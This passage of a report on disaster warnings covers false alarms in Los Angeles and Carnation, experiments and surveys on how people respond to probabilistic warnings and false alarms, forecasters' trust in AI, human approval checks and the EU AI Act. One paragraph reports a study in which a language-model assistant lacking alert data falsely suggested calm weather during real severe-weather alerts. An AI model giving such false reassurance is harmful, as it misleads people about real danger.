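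After an inquiry, the office of congressman Robert Garcia concluded in May 2025 that staff had drawn the right area on the map. The message went to the whole county because the outline did not reach the federal system that distributes alerts, probably due to a network fault. Genasys's software showed staff no warning that the outline was missing. Overloaded phone masts probably caused the repeated alerts. Genasys then added checks to prevent alerts from being sent without a map.

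A more serious failure during the same fires attracted less attention at first. In western Altadena, where almost all the victims of the Eaton Fire died, evacuation orders came hours after the fire had begun to threaten homes. A missing alert is much harder to notice than the false one, which nearly everyone in the county could see on their phones.

Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, has a siren to warn of a failure of the Tolt dam, which could send a wave 30 feet (9 metres) high through the town. The city of Seattle owns the dam and tests the siren every Wednesday at noon. On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the system accidentally set off the siren, which sounded for more than 40 minutes, with a recorded voice announcing that the dam had failed.

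According to Nautilus, many residents drove west and met a traffic jam. Collienne Becker drove east towards friends on higher ground, but a horse trailer had blocked the road, so she went home and waited to die. A passing driver who had read a Facebook post told her it was a false alarm.

Seven more false alarms followed in the next four years. After the sixth of the eight, in August 2023, Carnation declared a state of emergency to press Seattle for repairs. Seattle replaced the system that autumn, but people inside buildings could hardly hear the new sirens. Seattle then made them louder, and in March there was another false alarm. Carnation's mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, but nobody else came. Becker now says she would wait and check before leaving.

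Waiting to check whether an alarm is real can be reasonable. If the dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year and the siren sounds falsely twice a year, an alarm has about a one in 20,000 chance of being real. At the 800,000 euros per life that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, certain escape from that risk is worth about 40 euros, which is not obviously more than a panicked drive out of town costs. Seattle can change this calculation only by making false alarms much rarer or by giving residents a fast way to confirm a real one.

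### Which remedies would have helped

These cases can help show what a better or more honest forecast would have changed. The judgements in the table are less certain than the timelines because they are about what might have happened.

| Case | Would a stated uncertainty have helped? | Might a learned model have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2011 | Yes, if it included the bias in large magnitudes | Perhaps, if trained on simulated giant earthquakes |
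| Anak Krakatau, 2018 | No, because nothing triggered a forecast | Perhaps, with sensors near the volcano |
| Hunga Tonga, 2022 | Yes, on distant coasts | Unlikely |
| Palu, 2018 | Only for the decision to end the warning | Unlikely |
| Valencia, 2024 | Little | Little |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | No | No |
| Carnation, 2020 to 2024 | No | No |

Japan's case is the strongest argument for stating uncertainty, but it also shows that the stated range has to be right. If seismologists had given the magnitude as 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, PTF would have excluded every earthquake above 8.3, because it drops sources more than two standard deviations from the best estimate. A magnitude of 9.0 would have been 5.5 standard deviations away. The quick magnitude had a known tendency to be too low in giant earthquakes, so a useful range would have had to extend much further above the estimate than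 below it. The agency's reform makes a crude version of this adjustment by switching to the maximum magnitude.

A network trained only on Japanese records would have had the same weakness, because those records contained no magnitude 9 earthquake. In a hurricane experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the strongest storms from a model's training data. Their results suggest that the network might have forecast a large tsunami when an enormous one was coming. Simulated earthquakes could fill the gap if someone thought a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible there and included it, but experts before 2011 expected at most a magnitude 8.

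The warning at Anak Krakatau failed for lack of a measurement. With data from instruments on the volcano or in the strait, a trained detector could have looked for a collapse, but so could a simple rule that sounds an alarm when the sea rises abnormally fast. For Hunga Tonga, a model would have had almost no data to train on, since no eruption had produced a comparable pressure wave since Krakatoa in 1883. Officials could still have said openly that the wave height was unknown and kept people off the beaches in Peru and Japan until gauges measured the waves.

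Officials in Valencia already had enough evidence to consider an alert at 17:20. A better flood forecast might have brought that discussion forward, but a probability might also have given them something else to debate. A threshold agreed in advance, with the text already written in both languages, would have removed most of the steps that took up the time. The authority could also have let the system send the alert automatically at a given river flow unless an official objected within a few minutes. Officials would then have had to make a decision to withhold an alert, though the system would have sent some false ones.

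Automatic sending would make faults like those in Los Angeles and Carnation more dangerous, because no one would check the message first. Neither fault involved forecasting. Ordinary engineering can prevent such faults, for example with software that blocks any alert without a map, or a test mode that physically disconnects the sirens.

### What case reports leave out

Inquiries follow deaths and public anger, so they cover failures far more often than successes. Seven famous cases cannot show how often earthquake magnitudes mislead warning centres or how often officials hesitate, and counting the cases by type would mostly show which disasters caused a scandal. Investigators also know what happened next, which makes the flow data from Valencia's ravines look decisive now. Nobody has counted how often similar readings were followed by no flood.

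The type of inquiry also affects which causes it finds. A criminal court looks for a person who had a duty to act, so the Valencia investigation concentrates on a minister and her deputy. The Japan Meteorological Agency reviewed its own system and found mainly technical faults. A criminal judge in Japan might have asked who decided to trust the magnitude estimate, and an engineer reviewing the Valencia alert might have asked why it needed a minister's approval.

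Studying successes in the same detail would help to correct this. In July 2025 Japan's first magnitude estimate was 0.8 units too low, compared with 1.1 in 2011. If the earthquake had been as close to Japan as the one in 2011, that error might have led to another inquiry.

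## Experiments and field studies on how people respond to warnings

A correct and timely warning protects only the people who act on it. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 per cent of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned of "certain death". Four years later, about two-thirds of residents in some of New York's most exposed areas stayed at home during Superstorm Sandy. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites both cases and suggests that the way the authorities described the risk may be partly to blame. Other researchers have studied whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, and whether people trust a machine's warning less than an official's.

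### A game about icy roads

LeClerc, at the University of Washington, tested different kinds of forecast with a computer game in which students managed a town's roads through 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in game money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, in which case the penalty was $6,000. Under the cost-loss rule, a player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. Players who did well won a few real dollars.

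Every player saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and a control group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. Another group saw yes-or-no advice from a computer that applied the 17 per cent rule but didn't show the probability. The forecasts had an average error of 1.8°C in one half of the game and 3.6°C in the other. The table covers the 150 players who had the more accurate forecasts first.

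| What players saw besides the temperature | Loss per night, good forecasts | Loss per night, poor forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Yes-or-no advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Chance as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Chance as days in 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

The loss is the average amount by which a player's choices fell short of the best possible ones. LeClerc calculated it from the chance of freezing, not from the temperature that followed, so players got no credit for lucky gambles. Players who saw a probability had a loss about a third lower than the control group's and trusted the forecasts more. The yes-or-no advice made no significant difference, although following it every night would have given a perfect score.

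The probability also changed how players reacted to errors. When the forecasts got worse, players who saw no probability salted less often, and their rate fell from 63 to 58 per cent of the nights when salting was the better choice. The rate for players who saw a probability rose from 64 to 72 per cent. Salting more was the right response, because larger errors made freezing more likely. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had reported the same two benefits.

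Neither benefit appeared among the other 134 players, who had the poor forecasts first. They did about equally well whichever forecast format they saw. They also rated their trust in the good forecasts lower (2.4) than players who had seen those first (2.9). An authority that has just issued a run of poor forecasts may therefore gain little by adding probabilities to the next ones.

A more serious weakness is that when the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 per cent, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not. Most players apparently considered a one-in-five chance small enough to ignore. Players who described their own threshold for salting put it at 27 to 31 per cent on average, and only 2 of the 155 who saw probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

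LeClerc relates such gambles to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 would die. People tend to gamble when every option looks like a loss, and those who receive a warning usually face that kind of choice, between a certain loss if they leave and a possible disaster if they stay.

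The thresholds for deadly hazards are much lower than 17 per cent. Italy's tsunami centre now issues an alert when the chance of a large enough wave passes 2 per cent, and a family told only that figure might well stay on the beach. The game is therefore clearer evidence for giving probabilities to officials, who can apply a threshold agreed in advance, than for putting them in an evacuation message. The players were also doing an official's job, since they were protecting a town's budget and not themselves.

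Two further experiments tested ways to make the advice more persuasive. In one, with 164 students, LeClerc explained the advice to some players with the cost-loss arithmetic and to others with a comparison to tossing a coin many times. Neither explanation improved their decisions or their trust. In the other, with 170 students, players saw the advice and the probability together. Their choices cost $1,034 to $1,054 a night on average, against $1,121 for the control group. But when the chance of freezing was small, just above the threshold, they still failed to salt on 51 to 60 per cent of nights, about as often as the control group (55 per cent).

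### False alarms in the laboratory

The advice in these games often gave false alarms, as even good advice does when the threshold for giving it is a low chance of frost. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether people would follow the advice more often if it gave fewer false alarms. It analysed data from 354 students, who each played 60 nights with a penalty of $5,000, so the best threshold was 20 per cent. Different groups received advice based on thresholds of 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, and half of the groups with advice also saw the chance of freezing.

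The table uses figures from LeClerc's thesis, with the missed frosts calculated by subtraction. The compliance score compares players' choices with those of people who had no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Frosts missed (of 18) | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
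|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability at the 20 per cent threshold cut the average cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, where the best possible was $920. This was a large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations. Compliance also rose by about 0.6 standard deviations.

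The group that received the most false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. But the 10 per cent threshold produced advice to salt on 56 nights out of 60, so players could learn almost nothing from it about which nights were dangerous. They may have ignored the advice because it was useless, without losing faith in the forecaster.

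In Woo's model of tsunami warnings, compliance can fall after false alerts, and Roulston and Smith assumed that raising the warning threshold would greatly increase the public's response. The road-salting game showed no effect that strong. However, its false alarm ratios were all between 53 and 68 per cent, so it cannot show how people would respond to a system that was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

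### Tornado warnings in the United States

Researchers can use tornado warnings to test outside the laboratory whether false alarms make people careless, because about three in four warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. If they do, places with a higher share of false alarms should have more deaths or fewer people taking shelter.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to allow for each tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false alarm ratio was higher. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes,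 Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, cite an increase of 29 to 40 per cent from Simmons and Sutter's work. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter, so complacency is only one possible reason for the extra deaths.

Trainor's team surveyed households by phone within a month of each of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking people in an affected county what they had done. The survey was completed by 804 people. In counties with a higher false alarm ratio over the previous three years, people were less likely to have taken protective action. This agrees with the casualty study and is a more direct measure of how people respond to warnings.

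The same interviews showed that residents knew little about their county's false-alarm record. Their ratings of how often false alarms happened had a correlation of only 0.075 with the official ratio (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the full analysis, which also accounted for age, experience and other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's ratings.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even wider gap between what people believed about false alarms and the official figures. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states in 2016, including nearly 1,000 who lived in mobile homes, which give little protection from a tornado. On average, people thought that 39 per cent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms. The official ratio for their counties averaged 87 per cent, and the correlation between people's estimates and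 the official ratios was about 0.01.

In this survey, the official ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the study was large enough to detect a strong effect. For a typical difference between counties of about 15 percentage points, the odds of acting could be at most about 4 to 8 per cent lower. The number of warnings a county had received made no significant difference either.

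People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking shelter or collecting supplies. Each extra percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate went with 0.8 per cent higher odds of acting, so someone who guessed 60 per cent had about 27 per cent higher odds than someone who guessed 30. Expecting a false alarm seems unlikely to make anyone shelter, so the cause may run the other way, since people who shelter at every warning have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. Lim and colleagues note that an earlier survey found the opposite, with people who perceived more false alarms less likely to seek shelter.

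Residents did not seem to resent false alarms much. They expected to feel relieved and grateful after one, and no angrier than during the warning itself. About 58 per cent thought they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38 per cent also thought they would second-guess them. In explaining why they had not acted on a past warning, 1,341 people said they had not thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert.

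### Why the tornado studies disagree

One cause is that residents and the weather service define false alarms differently. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. When Trainor's interviewers asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a justified warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, such as a spotter's mistake or a lie, and 8.5 per cent did not know.

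Suppose a county received ten tornado warnings and a tornado touched down inside the warned area once. The official false alarm ratio would be 90 per cent. If five of the other nine storms brought down trees or produced a tornado in the next county, a resident who regarded those five warnings as justified would count only four false alarms, or 40 per cent. Residents also have little chance to learn the official figure, because the weather service does not tell them when a warning was false or publish the yearly ratio.

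If people do not know the false alarm ratio, it is less obvious how it could affect them. They could still react to their experience of false alarms without being able to put a number on it. Trainor and colleagues found lower trust in local weather providers where the official ratio was higher, with a correlation of −0.12. False alarms could therefore affect behaviour by reducing trust, but this correlation is very weak.

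The official ratio is also a poor measure of what any one person has experienced. The counties in Lim's surveys had an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one more confirmed tornado could change a county's ratio by 8 percentage points. For about 30 per cent of respondents, the official ratio was 100 per cent. Because counties are large, a person at one end may have received none of the warnings for the other end.

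Trainor's result is also weakened by the sample. The 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so the study had at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. Some of the storms produced violent tornadoes and others none, and people have more reason to shelter when they can see a violent one coming. A few unusual storms could therefore create or hide a link between a county's false alarm ratio and how people responded. Older people were overrepresented, with 31 per cent of the sample over 65 compared with 13 per cent of the counties' population. The response rate was only 11 per cent, largely because interviewers called each number at most four times and often reached nobody.

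Lim's surveys covered many more counties but relied on people's memories of warnings that might have been months or years old. They also took place after phone alerts had become common, which may have changed how people respond. Simmons and Sutter's data did not depend on memory and included the people who died, whom surveys miss. Unlike the road-salting game, none of the three studies could vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same.

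The studies suggest that ordinary false alarms reduce compliance only a little, if at all. This fits field research on hurricanes, cited by LeClerc, in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again. Carnation, where a dam siren had sounded falsely eight times and never for a real failure, is a much more extreme case. If an authority raises its warning threshold for a deadly hazard to protect future compliance, it will miss more events for a benefit that researchers have had trouble finding.

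### Warnings from machines

In the studies above, the warnings came from a weather service or from an adviser in a game, and people might respond differently if they knew that an AI system had issued them. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Their trust and their intention to protect themselves rose further when both sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, participants tended to follow the higher warning level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

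If people behave the same way in a real emergency, a private AI service could lead them to act when an authority had decided not to warn, but could not easily stop them from acting on a warning the authority had given. This would be fairly safe when the official system had missed an event. However, the number of false alarms the public acted on would then depend on the app that warned most readily, rather than on the authority.

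In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran emergency-preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports that the AI-written ones caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Researcher Lucy Atkinson pointed out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. The article gives no sample size or effect size. An advertisement about preparing for cold weather is very different from an evacuation order, and a message's wording is a separate matter from who people believe sent it.

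Neither study tested what happens after a machine makes a mistake. Researchers in Hong Kong designed an experiment to test this, with 420 participants and a simulated social media post about an approaching hurricane. The post would come from either an AI system or a person, and would give either the right directions to a shelter or a wrong address that local people would recognise. Comparing the four versions would show whether the same mistake reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person. The researchers expected that it would, but they presented the design in July 2025 without results. With about 105 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect such a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation.

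A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, suggests that people may follow an automated guide too readily after it makes mistakes. A robot led participants through a simulated burning building, and nearly three in five followed it into mortal danger even after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. People in an unfamiliar building may feel that a poor guide is better than none, so the study does not show that they would obey a phone alert as readily in their own street.

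*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Geunsik Lim, 2026) presents a system that combines a risk score with a language model to recommend what each user should do. In a simulation with an ordinary text message, "Flood risk in your area", only 42 per cent of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. In a study of 52 users, those who received the AI's recommendations rated their mental workload at 41 on a standard scale, compared with 59 for generic alerts. But the generic alert does not tell people what to do, so a specific message written by a person, such as an instruction to go upstairs, might have worked just as well as the AI's recommendations. Lim also developed the system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

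Experts interviewed for *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) say that officials already use AI to write to the public, even though most emergency agencies forbid it. In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect AI-generated graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind. Residents had no easy way to tell it was wrong, because it came from the official they would normally trust. The experiments that label a warning as coming from an AI do not cover this case, in which an AI's mistake appears to come from a person.

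People may also ask a chatbot whether an official warning is serious. In Lim, Liu and Egnoto's surveys, 55 per cent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on the language model Claude in 69 cases where the US weather service had issued a real alert. When the assistant had no access to the alerts, it gave the impression that conditions were calm in 26 cases, or 38 per cent. Instructing it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not reduce this share, which was then 45 per cent.

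Giving the assistant the alerts eliminated the false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases that had no alert. Only a version with both the alerts and carefully written instructions avoided both errors. A single rater judged all the answers in the alert cases, and the study did not measure how users would respond. Still, a reassuring answer could matter a great deal to someone already inclined to stay.

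### Choices on a screen and flight from a real hazard

In a laboratory, researchers can present two groups with the same danger and change only the message, which no field study of tornadoes could do. But the danger is not real, and a student who wrongly leaves a virtual road unsalted loses a few dollars at most. In a real emergency, a parent who wrongly stays at home may lose a child, while leaving may mean finding a car, fetching an elderly relative, abandoning a pet and driving into a traffic jam. People in LeClerc's account gave the cost of travel, dangers on the road and fear of looters as reasons for refusing to evacuate. A survey that asks whether someone "would evacuate" leaves out most of these obstacles.

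The games also give people far more practice than real life does. LeClerc's players made at least 60 decisions in one sitting and saw the result immediately after each one, so they could learn how reliable the forecasts were. Someone on a Mediterranean beach may get one serious tsunami warning in a lifetime. Psychologists have found that people who have lived through many days without a rare event tend to underestimate its likelihood, and judge it differently from people who have read its probability. Residents of a coast that has had no tsunami for 50 years may therefore react less strongly to a stated 5 per cent chance than students who see the figure for the first time.

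Most participants in online experiments also decide alone, whereas a family facing a real warning may see neighbours packing, hear a siren or phone a friend before deciding. Neighbours can spread a sensible response as easily as a mistaken one, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate compliance.

Field interviews cover responses to real rather than imagined danger, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. Phone location data could show who left and when without interviews. A weather service could combine such data with an experiment by randomly varying the wording of its less serious alerts, for example by adding the probability to half of its strong wind warnings. For a tsunami, it could not justify sending some people a message that it expected to work less well.

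## Interviews with forecasters and the legal duties of warning agencies

A forecaster or duty officer usually decides how far to rely on an automated warning before it reaches the public. Researchers have often asked these professionals what makes them trust a system, but have seldom measured what they do on shift. Officials also have to consider whether they could defend the decision in court.

### What US forecasters say they need

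AI2ES, a US research institute for trustworthy AI in weather forecasting, has done some of the most detailed work. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. The forecasters reviewed prototype AI products for severe storms or coastal fog. None opposed the use of AI, though some feared that it would replace them. Reservations were more common in the later interviews, when forecasters had more experience of such products. The researchers caution that opponents of AI may have declined to take part or kept their views to themselves.

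The team told 17 of the forecasters that the product was AI and described it to the other 12 only as "new guidance". When the 12 learned at the end that it was AI, none said that this lowered their opinion of the product. Several cared only about how often the forecasts were right. One expected to think more highly of a product that used machine learning, but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to judge it.

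In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) examined the 16 storm interviews more closely. Forecasters rated a product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a brief introduction, then read six further pieces of information about it. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters refused to give one because they had too little information. Information about the product's past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16. Several of them mentioned the reliability diagram, a chart that shows how well calibrated a forecast is.

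The forecasters were less wary of distribution shift. Nine of them learned that the developers had trained a storm product on the output of one weather model and then applied it to another. Only two trusted it less as a result, and four trusted it more, some because the storms appeared where they expected them.

They also disagreed about how much they needed to know about how a model works. One would "latch on to it right away" if it performed well, while another said, "I don't trust black boxes." Several wanted training on how a model works before the storm season, because they have no time to study it during an emergency. The study interviewed only 16 people, so it can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

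### Trial periods in Europe

*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops held with 50 duty forecasters in 2024 and 2025. The workshops at two of the three offices included discussion of machine-learned models. Participants wanted these models to do at least as well as physics-based ones, including in extreme weather. They also wanted time to get to know them, and asked for a trial of at least 6 to 12 months in which both kinds run side by side.

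Other weather services are similarly cautious. *AICON* (2026) describes a learned model from Germany's weather service. The service's forecasters have been comparing it with existing models in their daily work since September 2025, ahead of its full deployment. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* says the service does not use purely AI models in its operational output and is exploring ways to blend them with physics-based ones.

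A year-long trial should expose faults that appear in ordinary weather, but it will rarely include a severe storm, so the Norwegian forecasters also asked for case studies of rare events.

The forecasters wrote notes on how well existing models forecast different kinds of weather and placed each note on a board according to how sure they were. They placed 81 per cent of the notes on the confident side. Many of their opinions matched known weaknesses of the models, but nobody at the workshops scored the forecasters' judgement against measurements. Norway mainly checks its orange and red warnings afterwards, so forecasters get little feedback on the yellow ones. They asked for that to change.

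### Stated trust and measured judgement

People's reasons for trusting a system can depend on how researchers ask. In Cains's interviews, information about the developers raised trust for 11 of the 16 forecasters, partly because the teams included working forecasters. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which knowing the developers was the least important factor. For *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed participants in a 2021 forecasting experiment and found few differences in how they judged machine-learning and other products. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed more from one another in what they considered important.

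The 2024 experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. At a US test centre for severe weather, participants rated week-ahead forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and GFS, the American physics-based global model. They judged GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on 4. McGovern reports that participants preferred GFS more often than it had the best objective scores, probably because its maps had more realistic detail.

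The experts may have undervalued the learned models, or their preference may have been sensible, because a smooth map can have a small average error and still lack the detail that a storm forecaster needs. The organisers compared every forecast with GFS's own reconstruction of the weather, which may have helped GFS. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment does not show which model they would have followed if they had had to issue a warning.

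### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people flying a simulated aircraft made both mistakes. Those with a reliable but imperfect automated monitoring aid missed more events than those who watched the instruments unaided. The participants were students, and professional forecasters might check more carefully.

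People can also err by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The same person can trust a system too much until it fails badly, and too little afterwards. McGovern reports that forecasters worry about relying on AI outside the conditions it was trained for.

Direct measurements from warning centres are scarce, so the best evidence comes from an emergency call centre. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software detected a possible arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed cases with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

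The software on its own had detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, against 77.5 per cent for unaided dispatchers, but giving dispatchers its alerts did not clearly improve their decisions. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, because only about one in eight was for a real cardiac arrest. They also recognised most of the cases in the trial without help, which left little room for improvement. There was no sign in the trial that dispatchers accepted alerts too readily, but a tsunami officer who sees one serious alert in ten years may behave quite differently.

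### When a human check adds safety

An example with invented figures shows when requiring human approval reduces losses. Suppose a system proposes 100 warnings, of which 10 are for real events. Each warning issued causes a loss of 1 unit, and each event without a warning causes a loss of 20. An officer checks the proposals and rejects 45 of the 90 false ones, but also 1 of the 10 real ones.

| | No check | Check, event costs 20 | Check, event costs 100 |
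|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 100 | 54 | 54 |
| Cost of warnings | 100 | 54 | 54 |
| Cost of missed events | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 154 |

The check saves 26 units for the milder hazard but adds 54 for the deadlier one, even though the officer is equally skilful in both cases. The example also assumes that checking takes no time. If checking made even one more real warning arrive too late, it would save little even for the milder hazard.

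An officer's check is most useful when the officer has information the machine lacks, for example that a gauge is broken. If the officer sees only the machine's output, approval mostly adds delay. Swiss avalanche forecasters have two hours and reports from observers in the field, so their check can be very useful. For an earthquake alert, ten seconds of checking could use up most of the warning time.

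Requiring an officer's approval also does nothing about missed events, because the officer has nothing to approve when the system proposes no warning. An agency could address this by letting staff issue or raise a warning on their own authority, but requiring a second person's agreement to lower one. It should also record what the system proposed, what the officer did and what happened next. Over several years, these records would show whether the officers' changes had improved the warnings.

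### Chatbots in emergency offices

Some officials use AI that their agency has never tested. Bittle reports that emergency managers are often poor at writing public messages because they use jargon and leave out information they assume people have. A chatbot can help with both problems. Hundreds of companies now sell AI tools to emergency managers. In Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), warning was one of the functions emergency managers most often called critical.

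The county manager in Alabama who published the inaccurate hurricane graphic in October 2026 wanted local organisations to take the risk seriously. A meteorologist noticed the error and called Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Myers said that the chatbot had done what the manager wanted, but that the result "was not meteorologically accurate". The manager had asked it for a graphical forecast, which takes expertise to check.

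The Washington Post reported in January 2026 that a US National Weather Service office had published a wind forecast map of Idaho with invented place names, including "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that staff had used generative AI to make the base map. Local people could see at once that the names were wrong, but few could have noticed if the map had shown dangerous wind in the wrong place.

A ban does not prevent such errors if staff use chatbots anyway, and it discourages those staff from asking a colleague to check the result. An agency could instead let a chatbot simplify the wording of a message, while the agency's own software fills in the place, time and alert level from the official forecast.

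### What the EU AI Act covers

Among permitted AI systems, the EU's AI Act regulates those it classes as high-risk most strictly. Annex III lists many of these by use. For emergency services, the list covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or ambulances, or decides which patients need care first. The list does not mention systems that forecast a hazard, choose an alert level or send a public warning.

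A model that ranks emergency calls during a flood would therefore be high-risk, while one that decides whether to warn the town would probably not be. Another entry in Annex III covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A machine-learning earthquake detector could fall under that entry if it shuts off a gas network, but would not if it only sends phone alerts. Courts have not yet tested this reading, because the duties do not apply yet.

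The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a tsunami decision matrix is not legally an AI system. This makes sense for a law about AI, but the Act therefore classifies warning systems by how they work and what they are for, regardless of how reliable they are.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it.

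One of the postponed duties addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Developers of a high-risk system must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, and override or stop the system. A warning agency outside the Act could adopt the same requirements voluntarily. Another article requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, whether or not the system is high-risk, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

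The European academies' review would go further than the Act. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* summarises the review's call for careful ethical oversight and human control. PEASEC, a German research group whose head helped write the review, adds that the review also calls for benchmarks and supervised tests before deployment. The recommendations published with SAPEA's review include a formal technical assessment of the risks of AI tools for crisis management. These measures would also cover public warning systems, but they are only advice.

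### International guidance on stating uncertainty

The ITU and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) provide more guidance on the format of warnings than on AI. The ITU has adopted the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that lets one message go to sirens, phones and broadcasters, and the WMO encourages its members to use it. The format has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty.

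The certainty field is too coarse for deadly hazards. It uses "likely" for a chance above about 50 per cent and "possible" for any lower chance still worth considering. Italy issues a tsunami alert when the chance passes 2 per cent, and forecasts of 3 and 45 per cent would both count as "possible". An agency can add the exact figure in an optional field, but receiving organisations must know to look for it.

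WMO guidelines on impact-based warnings describe a matrix that sets a warning's colour by the likelihood of an event and the severity of its effects. In the British version, severe effects can justify a yellow warning even when their likelihood is very low. A one-page matrix can therefore include uncertainty, although the Mediterranean tsunami matrix does not.

The ITU, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme worked together in an expert group on AI for natural disasters. The group's technical reports do not bind any agency, and its report on communications gives little practical help to agencies that plan to let a model send warnings.

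### The L'Aquila trial

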